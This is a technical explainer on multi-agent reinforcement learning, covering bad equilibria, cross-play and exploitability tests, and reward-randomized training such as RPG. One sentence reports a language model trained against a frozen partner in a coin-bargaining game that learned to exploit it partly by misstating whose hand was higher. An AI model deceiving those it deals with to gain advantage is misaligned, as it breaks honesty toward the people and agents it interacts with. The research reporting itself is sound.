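# Varying rewards, environments and opponents to avoid bad equilibria in multi-agent training

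## How multi-agent training settles into bad outcomes

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. Researchers use it to train players of team video games, simulated cars that have to merge and give way, and, more recently, language models that bargain with one another. Each agent learns against others that are also learning, and training often settles into a poor outcome where all the agents defect, or all accept a small, safe payoff when a larger one was available. One family of remedies changes the game during training by altering the rewards, the simulated world or the opponents. The original game is the one with the settings the designer cares about, in which the agents must finally perform. A perturbed game is a copy with changed settings, useful only for training.

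### Agents, rewards and equilibrium

An agent observes its world and chooses actions according to a rule called its policy. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function from all the agent's observations so far to a probability for each available action. The paper's agent, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Its policy was a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers. The agent receives numerical rewards as it acts, and training gradually adjusts the network to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one full game.

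Designers usually build the reward as a weighted sum:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each feature φ records an event, such as a collision, and its reward weight w sets how much that event counts. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), the reward for the simulated cars has terms for collisions, leaving the road, red lights, harsh braking and progress, among other things. At the "careful-driver" setting that the finished policy runs on, the penalty is 3.0 for leaving the road and 1.0 for running a red light. Environment parameters are everything else a designer can adjust in the simulator, such as maps, physics and starting positions.

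In self-play, an agent trains with or against current or past copies of itself. OpenAI Five, for example, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. If training settles, it naturally settles at an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. An equilibrium can have poor payoffs, and a degenerate equilibrium is one whose outcome the designer would consider poor.

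### The stag hunt

The standard small example is the stag hunt, which Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*. Two hunters are tracking a stag when a hare runs past. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to keep hunting the stag or catch the hare. The table gives one hunter's payoff, and the game is symmetric.

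| | Partner hunts stag | Partner takes hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | −10 |
| Take hare | 3 | 1 |

If both hunters hunt stag, they are in equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone gets 3 instead of 4. If both take hare, they are also in equilibrium, because a hunter who switches alone gets −10 instead of 1. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, where each gets 4 instead of 1.

Let q be the probability that the partner hunts stag. The average reward is 4q − 10(1 − q) = 14q − 10 for hunting stag and 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1 for taking the hare. Stag is the better choice only when 14q − 10 > 2q + 1, which means q > 11/12, so hare is still better with a partner who hunts stag nine times out of ten.

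That threshold determines which outcome the hunters learn. Policy-gradient training, the usual method, moves each agent's probabilities in whichever direction raises its expected reward. If the two hunters choose stag with probabilities p and q, the slope of the first hunter's payoff in p is 12q − 11, and the slope of the second's in q is 12p − 11. These add up to 12(p + q) − 22, so p + q rises if it starts above 11/6 and falls if it starts below. Suppose the starting values of p and q are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The pairs that sum to more than 11/6 form a triangle of area 1/72 in one corner of the unit square of possible starts. So about 1.4% of random starts lead to stag, and almost all the rest lead to hare.

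The triangle is the stag equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which learning ends there. It shrinks fast as the risk grows, and with a loss of −100 for hunting stag alone, it contains only about one starting point in 5,200. This calculation assumes small steps and exact payoffs, which real training lacks, but Tang and colleagues found the same trend in experiments. They ran a widely used policy-gradient algorithm on this game with losses from −5 to −100, and it rarely reached stag, succeeding less often as the loss grew. They also prove a bound on the chance of finding stag.

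### Four different failures

A reward curve that has gone flat at a disappointing level could mean several things, and the remedies differ.

The hare outcome is a low-payoff equilibrium in a game that also has a better equilibrium, where the agents would stay if they reached it. The gap between the two payoffs can be arbitrarily large. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves this with a game in which two agents share a payoff of 0 if both choose action A, a large payoff K if both choose B, and a penalty if they differ. Both choosing A is an equilibrium however large K is. Proofs that policy-gradient methods converge near stable equilibria do not rule out the worse equilibrium, because, as *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) points out, local convergence leaves open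 which equilibrium the agents reach.

Like the bad equilibrium in the stag hunt, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma leaves both players worse off than if they had cooperated, but the incentives differ. With the payoffs that Baker (2020) uses in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets −2. Each player therefore gets 2 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Baker says that hunters abandon the stag out of fear, whereas prisoners defect out of both fear and greed. Two players who are both hunting stag can keep doing so without watching each other, but two cooperators cannot, because each would gain by defecting.

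Repetition can sustain cooperation, but not if the players know that the game will last a fixed number of rounds. All-defect is then the only equilibrium, and the learning algorithm is not at fault for finding it. In Baker's training games, each round leads to another with probability 0.9, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. With a partner who cooperates until the first betrayal and defects ever after, cooperating throughout earns 20 in expectation, while defecting at once earns 4. Cooperative equilibria therefore exist in these games, but Baker's ordinary selfish learners still converged to all-defect.

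Language models do the same, despite having absorbed many human habits of cooperation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used standard reinforcement learning to train open models from several families on three games of this type, and every model ended up playing greedily. In a game where they bargained over coins, the models told each other truthfully how much they valued the coins, then each proposed to take all of them. Rewarding each model for the total payoff does not fully fix the problem. Models trained that way earned 49.9 per round with each other, compared with 27.5 for two greedy models, but when one of them played a greedy model, it earned 17.5 and the greedy model earned 50.6. They lacked reciprocity, which means cooperating only with those who cooperate.

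When one side's gain is the other's loss, training fails in a third way, by never reaching an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, if one agent leans toward rock, its opponent learns to play paper, the first agent then learns to play scissors, and the cycle continues. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove that a broad family of learners keeps returning close to its starting point forever in such games, even though the average of the policies over training converges. In the *NashDreamer* (2026) experiments, a basic policy-gradient learner placed exactly at the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium moved away from it every time, and a larger bonus for random play only slowed the drift. If an operator stops training and deploys the last policy, its exploitability (room for an opponent to profit) depends on where in the cycle training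 stopped.

Learners may also fail to converge outside contests. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the usual equilibria of games with many steps are hard even to compute, so ordinary learners that update independently should not generally be expected to find them. Researchers therefore need to check whether the agents in a training run have reached an equilibrium.

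The remaining failure can't be detected within a single training run. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents must each send one of two symbols, and both score 1 if the symbols match. One training run settles on "always 0" and another on "always 1". Both pairs score perfectly, but a pair made of one agent from each run scores 0. The agents have learned a convention, which Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, describe as a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. The problem is well known in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints. Policies that score well together fail with partners from other training runs. Only cross-play, the test that pairs agents from separate runs, reveals the failure. Unlike hare or mutual defection, the outcome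 can be the best possible one in the original game, as long as the partner never changes.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that agents trained to avoid arbitrary conventions can be left with no signal to coordinate on, so removing every such convention may not solve the problem either.

Evidence is divided on whether language models escape this failure. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents that write their policies as computer code, and finds that they score well with their own copies but badly with independently written partners. One brittle habit is breaking ties alphabetically, which fails when two agents describe the same objects in different languages. In the same month, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, reported the best results so far for coding agents on two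 benchmarks of cooperation with unseen partners. The findings are compatible because the tasks differ and earlier methods did poorly on those two benchmarks, so agents could outperform them and still be far from coordinating reliably.

### What a designer can vary, and when

Three things are open to change during training: the rewards, the environment and the opponents.

Changing the rewards can change which equilibrium a given starting point leads to. In the stag hunt, if the payoff for hunting stag alone is raised from −10 to 0, hunting stag yields 4q and hunting hare yields 2q + 1, where q is the probability that the partner hunts stag. The threshold above which stag is the better choice drops from 11/12 to 1/2, so half of all random starts lead to stag. The agents keep hunting stag after the −10 is restored, because both hunting stag is also an equilibrium of the original game. A temporary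 change is not enough by itself in the prisoner's dilemma. If the two players split their winnings equally, cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does (2 against 1, or 1 against 0). Once the original payoffs are restored, betraying a cooperating partner again yields 4 rather than 2, so cooperation breaks down unless the agents have also learned to answer defection with defection.

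Changing the environment lets agents practise in different situations. Berner and colleagues varied the characters on each team and the items they bought in OpenAI Five's training games, to prepare the system for the range of strategies human opponents would try. Changing the opponents alters what each agent has to respond to. A hunter whose training partner always hunts stag faces q = 1, and learns to hunt stag from almost any start.

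Designers must also decide when to vary the rewards, environment and opponents. Tang and colleagues vary rewards across parallel runs. They draw many sets of reward weights, train a separate pair of agents on each, score every pair in the original game and keep the best. Baker gives the agents a new rule for sharing rewards in every episode, so a single policy has to work under all of them. A designer can also change rewards on a schedule within a single run. Over the ten months of OpenAI Five's training, its developers raised a weight called team spirit, which sets how far each character's reward depends on its teammates' rewards, from 0.3 to 1.0. They also varied the environment and opponents from game to game, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

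### One objective to predict from

All this variation makes it harder for the operator responsible for the finished system to predict its behaviour from the rewards in the original game. That prediction assumes each agent does well by those rewards given what the others do, and training in perturbed games weakens the assumption. Tang and colleagues note that policies that form an equilibrium in a perturbed game may not form one in the original, which is one reason they train the winning pair further on the original rewards. Rowe and colleagues face the problem in another form. Their cars draw new reward weights in every episode and receive them as an input, a method called reward conditioning, so the finished network can drive cautiously or aggressively, and the operator gets cautious driving by fixing the input.

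Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, compared the selected driver with one trained for that job alone and found what they call a diversity tax. Plain self-play with fixed reward weights got cars to their goals without a collision 99.29% of the time, while a network conditioned on varying weights for goals, collisions and leaving the road did so 94.70% of the time. Both trained for 1.5 billion steps, but a network that must learn many objectives may need longer, and Rowe and colleagues trained theirs for 25 billion.

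Not every kind of variation lowers the score. Marvi and colleagues also kept the driving weights fixed and varied the behaviour of the surrounding cars instead, rewarding half the cars for manoeuvres that made their neighbours' policies less certain. The resulting policy scored 99.41%, slightly above plain self-play. It also collided more often, in 2.25% of cases against 1.92%, so an operator who cared only about avoiding collisions would prefer plain self-play.

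## Finding out which failure a training run has

An operator has to test agents outside the training run to find out whether they have settled for the safe but lower payoff of hunting hare, are defecting, are cycling through strategies, or share a convention that outsiders don't know. The easiest test compares their payoffs with what a simple script would earn, and the most demanding one trains a new opponent against them. A fault in the learning algorithm can produce the same symptoms as several of these failures, so it is worth ruling out before changing the game.

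### Payoffs across seeds and against a script

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of the outcome was luck, so one run is never enough. Piche and colleagues trained language models with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the opponent's payoffs into account in each update. In most runs the models learned to cooperate, but in two of the eight they ended up playing greedily. In a game where two agents divide hats, books and balls, the trained agents averaged 109.8 with a standard deviation of 17.5 across seeds, while two scripted greedy players always get 82.5. A spread that wide can come from two quite different outcomes, which the mean would hide, so the operator should plot every seed as well as the mean.

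The operator also needs to know what the agents could have earned, which usually means writing a sensible joint strategy by hand and scoring it in the original game. In the hats and balls game, an agent following Piche and colleagues' cooperative script asks for all of an item when it values the item at 10 and its partner values it at 1, none when the values are reversed, and half when they are equal. In the stag hunt, the script is for both agents to hunt stag. If nobody can write a script that beats the agents, their disappointing payoff may be the best the game allows.

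A script that earns more reward could exist in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. To tell which game it is, the operator can keep one scripted agent and replace the other with a fresh learner trained on the original rewards. In a stag hunt, the learner hunts stag with a partner who always does so, while in a prisoner's dilemma it defects even though its partner always cooperates.

### Fixed opponents

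In a repeated game, agents may respond to how their partner treats them. Testing them against two scripts, one that always cooperates and one that always defects, reveals most of this. When Piche and colleagues paired the scripts with each other in the hats-and-balls game, the cooperator earned 68.3 and the defector 141.7. Their trained agents did much better than the cooperator against the defector, earning 82.0 to its 86.5, so they must have stopped cooperating early. Against the cooperator they earned 134 to its 102.7, taking some advantage of a partner that never retaliated.

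Both scripts are necessary. Against a constant defector, a reciprocating agent scores almost the same as one that always defects, and only the cooperative script separates them. But a reciprocating agent looks just like one that cooperates with everybody when its opponent always cooperates.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a longer list of 13 scripts, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, and grim trigger, which defects forever after one betrayal. Scripts make a controlled test because every model faces the same opponent, which does not adapt to it. After the two extremes, the most informative script is probably "suspicious" tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and copies from then on. An agent that plays grim trigger against it ends up in permanent mutual defection,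 a tit-for-tat agent alternates between betraying and being betrayed, and an agent that sometimes forgives gets back to cooperation. Operators whose agents will meet partners that make mistakes need to know which of these outcomes to expect.

Scripted opponents are hard to write for games that need conversation. In their coin-bargaining game, Piche and colleagues instead used models trained selfishly as the defectors and models trained on the total payoff as the cooperators. When Advantage Alignment agents played the selfish models, they earned 26.2 and the selfish models earned 30.0, a small loss compared with that of the unconditional cooperators.

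### Cross-play tables

Agents can do well on all of this and still depend on a convention that only their training partner follows. To check, the operator trains several runs and has player 1 from each run play with player 2 from every run. The diagonal of the resulting table holds the scores of pairs that trained together. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to summarize the table. The mean of the diagonal is the self-play score, the mean of the other entries is the cross-play score, and a large gap between them points to arbitrary conventions.

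In the symbol-matching game, for example, suppose that runs 1 and 3 settle on "always 0", and runs 2 and 4 on "always 1".

| Player 1 from | Player 2 from run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The self-play score is 1, the cross-play score is 4/12 or about 0.33, and the gap is 0.67. The pattern matters as much as the gap because it shows two conventions, each of which works perfectly between runs that share it. These groups are harder to see in bigger tables. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) finds them by dividing each pair's cross-play payoffs by their self-play payoffs and clustering the runs on the result. Its rule counts two runs that both score zero as perfectly similar, so the operator should first check the self-play scores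 on the diagonal.

An older version of the test divides the gap by the self-play score. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), agents on one small map averaged 30.44 with their training partners and 20.03 with strangers, a loss of 34.2%. On larger maps, where agents saw less of the game, the loss reached 71.7%. Two other games showed no such loss, presumably because the agents had no need to coordinate. A small gap can therefore mean that the task requires little coordination. The gap can also be small on demanding tasks. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers trained from five different seeds did as well with one another as with their own copies, within the normal variation between runs.

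The number of seeds also matters. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several separate values, so a handful of runs can miss a whole cluster. They also warn against treating each pair's score as a separate measurement. In one of their sets of eight seeds, three policies were noticeably weak. At least one of them appears in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, so the 28 scores are far from independent. For their error estimates, they use each seed in only one pairing.

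Seeds of the same program may also resemble each other more than agents from different developers would. Wolski and colleagues tested this with Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions. They built 22 variants of the code, kept the 11 that played competently, and found average scores of 4.89 between seeds of one variant and 4.85 between variants. The similar scores are reassuring, but the test covered only one game and one method, and the variants all came from the same team.

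### Exploitability

When one side's gain is the other's loss, a good score against strangers proves less. Rock beats scissors and still loses to paper. The operator needs to know how the agents would do against the worst opponent for them, which is what exploitability measures. For n players with policies π, where uᵢ is player i's expected payoff and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies:

exploitability(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [max over πᵢ′ of uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)]

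Each bracket is what one player would gain by switching to its best response while the others stay put. In a two-player zero-sum game the current payoffs cancel, which leaves the form that Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use, with J for player 1's expected payoff:

exploitability(π) = [max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2

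Take rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and let both players choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Against this policy, the three possible replies earn:

- rock: 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0
- paper: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25
- scissors: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25

The best reply is always paper. Player 1 could raise its payoff to 0.25 by switching to paper, and player 2 could lower player 1's payoff to −0.25 by doing the same, so the exploitability is (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. The players' average payoff against each other is 0, the same as at the equilibrium, so the weakness doesn't show in the reward curve. Some papers report the sum of the players' possible gains, called NashConv, which would be 0.5 here.

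Exploitability measures how stable the players' strategies are, not how good the outcome is. Two hunters who both take the hare are in equilibrium, so their exploitability is zero. Two cooperators in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma have an exploitability of 2. Low exploitability therefore rules out cycling, but it is also expected at a bad equilibrium.

In a large game, the best response can't be computed exactly because that would require going through every possible course of play. The usual substitute is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent against it. Because the agent no longer changes, this is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The trained opponent can't do better than the true best response, so its reward is a lower bound on the best response's reward.

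Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how loose that bound can be on opponents whose true exploitability they knew. Their trained exploiter, which combines a neural network with search, recovered 86% of the true value against a random player in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. Against a bot that always calls in Texas hold'em, it recovered only 69%, while a simple method built on poker knowledge recovered 99%. The trained exploiter did better against a random hold'em player, recovering 99% compared with 65% for the poker method, so it helps to try more than one kind of exploiter.

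A failed search is even weaker evidence. Timbers and colleagues' exploiter beat an early version of a chess agent but found nothing against later versions, even though the final agent could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. They suspect that the exploiter never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, the exploiter found that an agent that easily beat two established programs misjudged how the computer would score dead stones at the end of the game. Giving the agent more time to search for moves made the exploit slower to find, so the effort an exploiter needs is also informative. These experiments used 68 specialised AI chips for a day. In Leduc poker, the trained exploiter was about five million times slower than the exact calculation, so there is no reason to train one where an exact calculation is possible.

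In games that aren't zero-sum, the operator should record both sides' payoffs, because the newcomer can gain without hurting the agent. Piche and colleagues trained a small model against a frozen copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in the coin game. After about 50 steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, partly by misstating whose hand was higher. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, a fresh learner ended up cooperating, because cooperation earned it the highest reward.

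The newcomer must also pursue its own reward. If it tries only to hurt the agent, it will wreck the task in a cooperative game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one of the adversary's actions yields −1 whatever the agent does. The adversary always picks that action, so the agent can learn nothing. The paper's method allows only adversaries whose behaviour would be the best response to some possible partner, which excludes pure sabotage and leaves the failures that the agent could fix.

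### Faults that look like bad equilibria

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model by having it play both sides of noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a negotiation game. With plain policy-gradient updates, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters per response to almost nothing, until it answered with only a move. The paper places this collapse within 100 updates in one passage and after 200 steps in another. The model's score on maths problems fell from 35% to 12% around step 150, and after step 200 the gradients were close to zero. Someone watching only the gradients could easily have concluded that training had converged on a poor equilibrium.

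Liu and colleagues blame the collapse on noisy updates. A policy-gradient method usually compares each result with a baseline, its estimate of the normal result, and reinforces whatever the agent did in games that went better. Suppose the first player wins 65% of games and loses the rest, for an average of +0.3, while the second player averages −0.3. A single baseline for both roles would be 0, which ignores the advantage of going first. This makes the updates noisier, though it does not bias them on average.

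They gave each role in each game its own baseline b, a running average of that role's results R:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, and the update uses R − b

In the example, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second. With this change, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the model's average on general reasoning tests rose from 40% to 47%. The games, rewards and opponents stayed the same.

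Chance can also push learners towards a worse equilibrium. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) describes a game in which two agents get 12 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If they differ, the one choosing A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Starting from even odds, A is worth 6 on average and B is worth 4, so both agents should learn A. But there is a 1 in 16 chance that they choose differently in all four of their first four games. Both then see A earn 0 and B earn 6, and both move towards the worse equilibrium. Larger batches make this rarer. Corrado and Hanna instead coordinate the agents' choices during data collection so that no combination is under-represented, which raised the chance of reaching the best outcome by 10% to 20%.

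An operator can't identify this kind of fault from the payoff alone. When Piche and colleagues removed the baseline from their method in the coin game, the agents earned 26.96, close to the 27.5 that two greedy agents get. But these agents had barely changed from the untrained model and had not learned to be greedy. The operator should therefore read what the agents do, track the length of their outputs and the size of the gradients, and repeat a few runs with bigger batches or a better baseline, leaving the game unchanged. If more seeds then reach the good outcome, the game was not the problem.

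### The baseline to try first

For zero-sum games there is good evidence that tuning an ordinary algorithm should come before anything more elaborate. Rudolph and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, compared three general-purpose policy-gradient methods with four designed for games with hidden information. One of the three, magnetic mirror descent, makes plain what they have in common. At each step it picks the policy π that maximises

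expected value − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, πₜ)

KL measures how far apart two policies are. The α term regularizes the policy by pulling it towards a reference policy ρ. The last term keeps the new policy close to the current one, πₜ. When ρ is uniformly random, the α term works much like an entropy bonus, the reward for unpredictability that most policy-gradient programs already include.

Rudolph and colleagues ran the comparison on five games, including liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million distinct situations a player can face, yet their software computes exact exploitability in under two minutes. They tried 50 settings of each algorithm on each game with three seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then reran the five best settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, for another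 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because the best results in a large search are usually due partly to luck.

None of the four specialised methods outperformed the general ones. Two matched or nearly matched them in some games, and the other two were mostly far behind. The strength of the entropy bonus made a large difference. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, but popular software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01. An operator who gets an exploitable agent from a standard program with default settings may only need to raise this coefficient.

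Rudolph and colleagues limit their claims because four of their five games are closely related, they tested one version of each specialised approach, and they stopped every run at 10 million steps. Longer training might have changed the ranking of the methods. A strong bonus also does not always work, as the *NashDreamer* experiments on rock-paper-scissors showed. In games where most actions are useless, it keeps pushing the agent to try them. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, got lower exploitability in such games with a reference policy that moves during training.

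Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, prove that one policy-gradient method approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with imperfect information. The guarantee applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last. The equilibrium is also that of a regularized version of the game, which can differ from the equilibrium of the original.

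None of this helps with the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary policy gradients readily converge to a bad equilibrium. The operator has a reason to change the game in those cases, and in zero-sum games where tuning has failed.

| Symptom | Likely failure | First lever |
|---|---|---|
| A script pays more, and a fresh learner paired with it keeps to it | Low-payoff equilibrium | Vary reward weights across runs or for a time, or add partners who play the better strategy |
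| A script pays more, but a fresh learner abandons it; agents exploit an always-cooperate partner | Mutual defection | Vary how agents share rewards from episode to episode, so that reciprocity pays |
| Exploitability stays high in a zero-sum game while average payoffs look normal | Cycling | Tune the regularization, then vary payoffs or opponents |
| Self-play scores are high and cross-play scores low, often in blocks | Private convention | Vary partners and environment parameters |
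| Outputs shrink, gradients vanish, or results improve with bigger batches or a new baseline | Optimization fault | Repair the learning algorithm and leave the game alone |

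## Training on many reward weightings and keeping the best result

In the stag hunt, almost every starting policy leads agents to hunt hare, so restarting the same training run is unlikely to find a better equilibrium. Tang and colleagues' algorithm, Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient (RPG), searches over reward weights instead.

### How the algorithm works

RPG needs a reward that is a weighted sum of features, in the form given earlier. The operator then works through six steps:

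1. Choose a bound C_max, so that every weight lies between −C_max and C_max.
2. Draw N sets of weights at random, each of which defines a perturbed game.
3. Train a separate pair of policies on each perturbed game with an ordinary policy-gradient method. The runs are independent, so they can go in parallel.
4. Have every pair play the original game, and score it there.
5. Take the best pair, hold its policies fixed, and retrain its critic on the original rewards.
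6. Train the pair further in the original game.

The critic is a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come, and it usually supplies the baseline for policy-gradient updates. After step 3, it predicts perturbed rewards. Suppose eating an apple gave a reward of 5 in the perturbed game but gives 2 in the original. The critic still predicts 5, so eating the apple looks 3 points worse than predicted, and the update discourages a good action. A few updates like that could destroy the cooperation the search just found, so the critic needs a warm-up before the policies start to change again.

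The last step also works as a test. If the agents stop cooperating during this training, their cooperation depended on the perturbed rewards.

Training N separate pairs takes a lot of compute, and training one network for all the weightings would take less. Tang and colleagues tried that, but the network converged to a single kind of behaviour.

### Random rewards against random restarts

Two theorems compare RPG with plain restarts in the stag hunt. Let a = 4 be a hunter's payoff when both hunt stag, b = 3 for taking the hare while the partner hunts stag, c = −10 for hunting stag alone, and d = 1 when both take hare. Let ε = (a − b)/(d − c), which compares the advantage of stag with a reliable partner to its cost with an unreliable one. The first theorem states that plain policy gradient, from a uniformly random start, finds stag with probability

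P(stag) ≤ (2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²)

Stag is the better choice only when the partner hunts it with probability above 1/(1 + ε). If both hunters start below that threshold, each moves towards hare, which gives the other more reason to do the same. Two random starts both fall below it with probability 1/(1 + ε)², so a run reaches stag with probability at most 1 − 1/(1 + ε)². With the loss of −10, ε is 1/11, the threshold is 11/12, and the bound is 1 − (11/12)² = 23/144, or about 16%. Ten restarts therefore find stag at most about 82% of the time.

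That bound overstates how often plain learning succeeds, because it counts every start with at least one hunter above the threshold as a success. As calculated earlier, exactly 1/72 of starts lead to stag, so the chance that at least one of ten restarts does is only 13%.

In the second theorem, the operator draws all four payoffs independently and uniformly from the same range, trains a pair of agents with them, and repeats this N times. The probability that at least one pair learns to hunt stag is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is 99.4% when N is 10. To see why, we can sort the draws into four equally likely cases.

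| Payoffs drawn | Best choice | Where learning ends | Chance that both hunt stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b and c > d | Always stag | Both hunt stag | 1 |
| a < b and c < d | Always hare | Both take hare | 0 |
| a > b and c < d | Whatever the partner does | Both stag or both hare | 1/2 |
| a < b and c > d | The opposite of the partner | One of each | 0 |

The third row has 1/2 because the drawn payoffs favour stag as often as hare. Averaging the four rows gives a success rate of 3/8 per draw, so the exact failure rate is 5/8, slightly more than the theorem's 0.6. The difference hardly matters in practice, since at least one of ten draws still succeeds 99.1% of the time.

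The loss of −10 isn't in the table because the agents never face it while they are learning to hunt stag. It applies again only when the operator scores the pairs, and a pair that always hunts stag together never incurs it. Plain learning would need about 330 restarts for a 99% chance of getting a pair that hunts stag, or about 24,000 if the loss were −100. Random rewards would need ten draws in either case.

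This independence from risk has a limit, because the theorem assumes that learning runs until the hunters choose stag every time. Real policies usually keep some randomness, especially when training includes an entropy bonus. Suppose each hunter chooses stag 95% of the time. With the original loss of −10, the pair averages 3.28, well above the 1 that two hare hunters get, and further training leads back to stag. With a loss of −100, it averages about −1, so the operator would select a hare pair instead. Even if the operator chose the stag pair, fine-tuning would lead to hare because the pair's policies would lie outside stag's basin of attraction. Operators of high-risk games should therefore reduce any entropy bonus before scoring the pairs.

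The theorems also cover only one decision in a two-by-two game. In a larger game, nobody knows in advance what fraction of reward draws will lead to the good outcome.

### Monster-Hunt and Escalation

Tang and colleagues built two games on a five-by-five grid to test the method over longer sequences of moves. In Monster-Hunt, two agents share the grid with two apples and a monster that moves towards the nearer agent. An apple is worth 2. The agents get 5 each if they meet the monster together, but an agent who meets it alone loses 2.

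If the partner is present with probability q, the expected reward for meeting the monster is 5q − 2(1 − q) = 7q − 2, which is positive only when q is above 2/7. Two agents wandering at random share a square about one time in 25, so early in training, meeting the monster gives an average reward of about −1.7. The agents learn to avoid it before they can discover that catching it together is rewarded. If the penalty's weight is 0 instead of −2, the expected reward is 5q, which is never negative, so the agents have no reason to run away.

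Agents trained with plain policy gradient settled on eating apples. Tang and colleagues also tried methods designed to improve exploration, including random network distillation, which rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, and MAVEN, which makes a team of agents try different joint behaviours. Only RPG found the best equilibrium, in which the two agents stay together and chase the monster.

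However, no single weighting was reliably best. When Tang and colleagues removed only the penalty, some seeds produced a pair that chased the monster. With other seeds, the agents waited in a corner for the monster to come to them, which is also a cooperative equilibrium but a less rewarding one. An operator who guessed that the penalty was the problem, removed it and trained one pair could easily have got agents that wait. Sampling several weightings and scoring all the results protects against this.

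In Escalation, the longer two agents cooperate, the more one loses if the other stops first. Each agent earns 1 when they step onto a lit square together, and the light then moves to a neighbouring square. If only one agent follows it after L joint steps, that agent loses 0.9L and the game ends. After ten joint steps, an agent that follows the light gains 1 if its partner also follows and loses 9 otherwise. Ignoring later rewards, following is worthwhile only if the partner follows more than nine times out of ten. For every length of cooperation, there is an equilibrium in which both agents follow the light for that many steps and then stop together.

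Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, reran RPG on both games to compare it with their own method. In Monster-Hunt, plain policy gradient and random network distillation never got beyond eating apples, even over 20 runs. MAVEN also found the corner, and RPG found the apples, the corner and the chase. In Escalation, RPG was the only one of the existing methods they compared that found any cooperation. This helps confirm the earlier results, although the two papers share an author and the games were designed to show RPG's strengths. The rerun may also have used a different value for the apple than the original did, since Zhou and colleagues give it as 2 in their main text and 1 in their appendix.

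RPG missed one equilibrium in Monster-Hunt, in which the agents wait at an edge of the grid instead of in a corner. This is probably because waiting in either place produces the same event, a joint catch, so no weighting of the events favours the edge over the corner. Reward randomization can separate only behaviours that differ in the chosen features.

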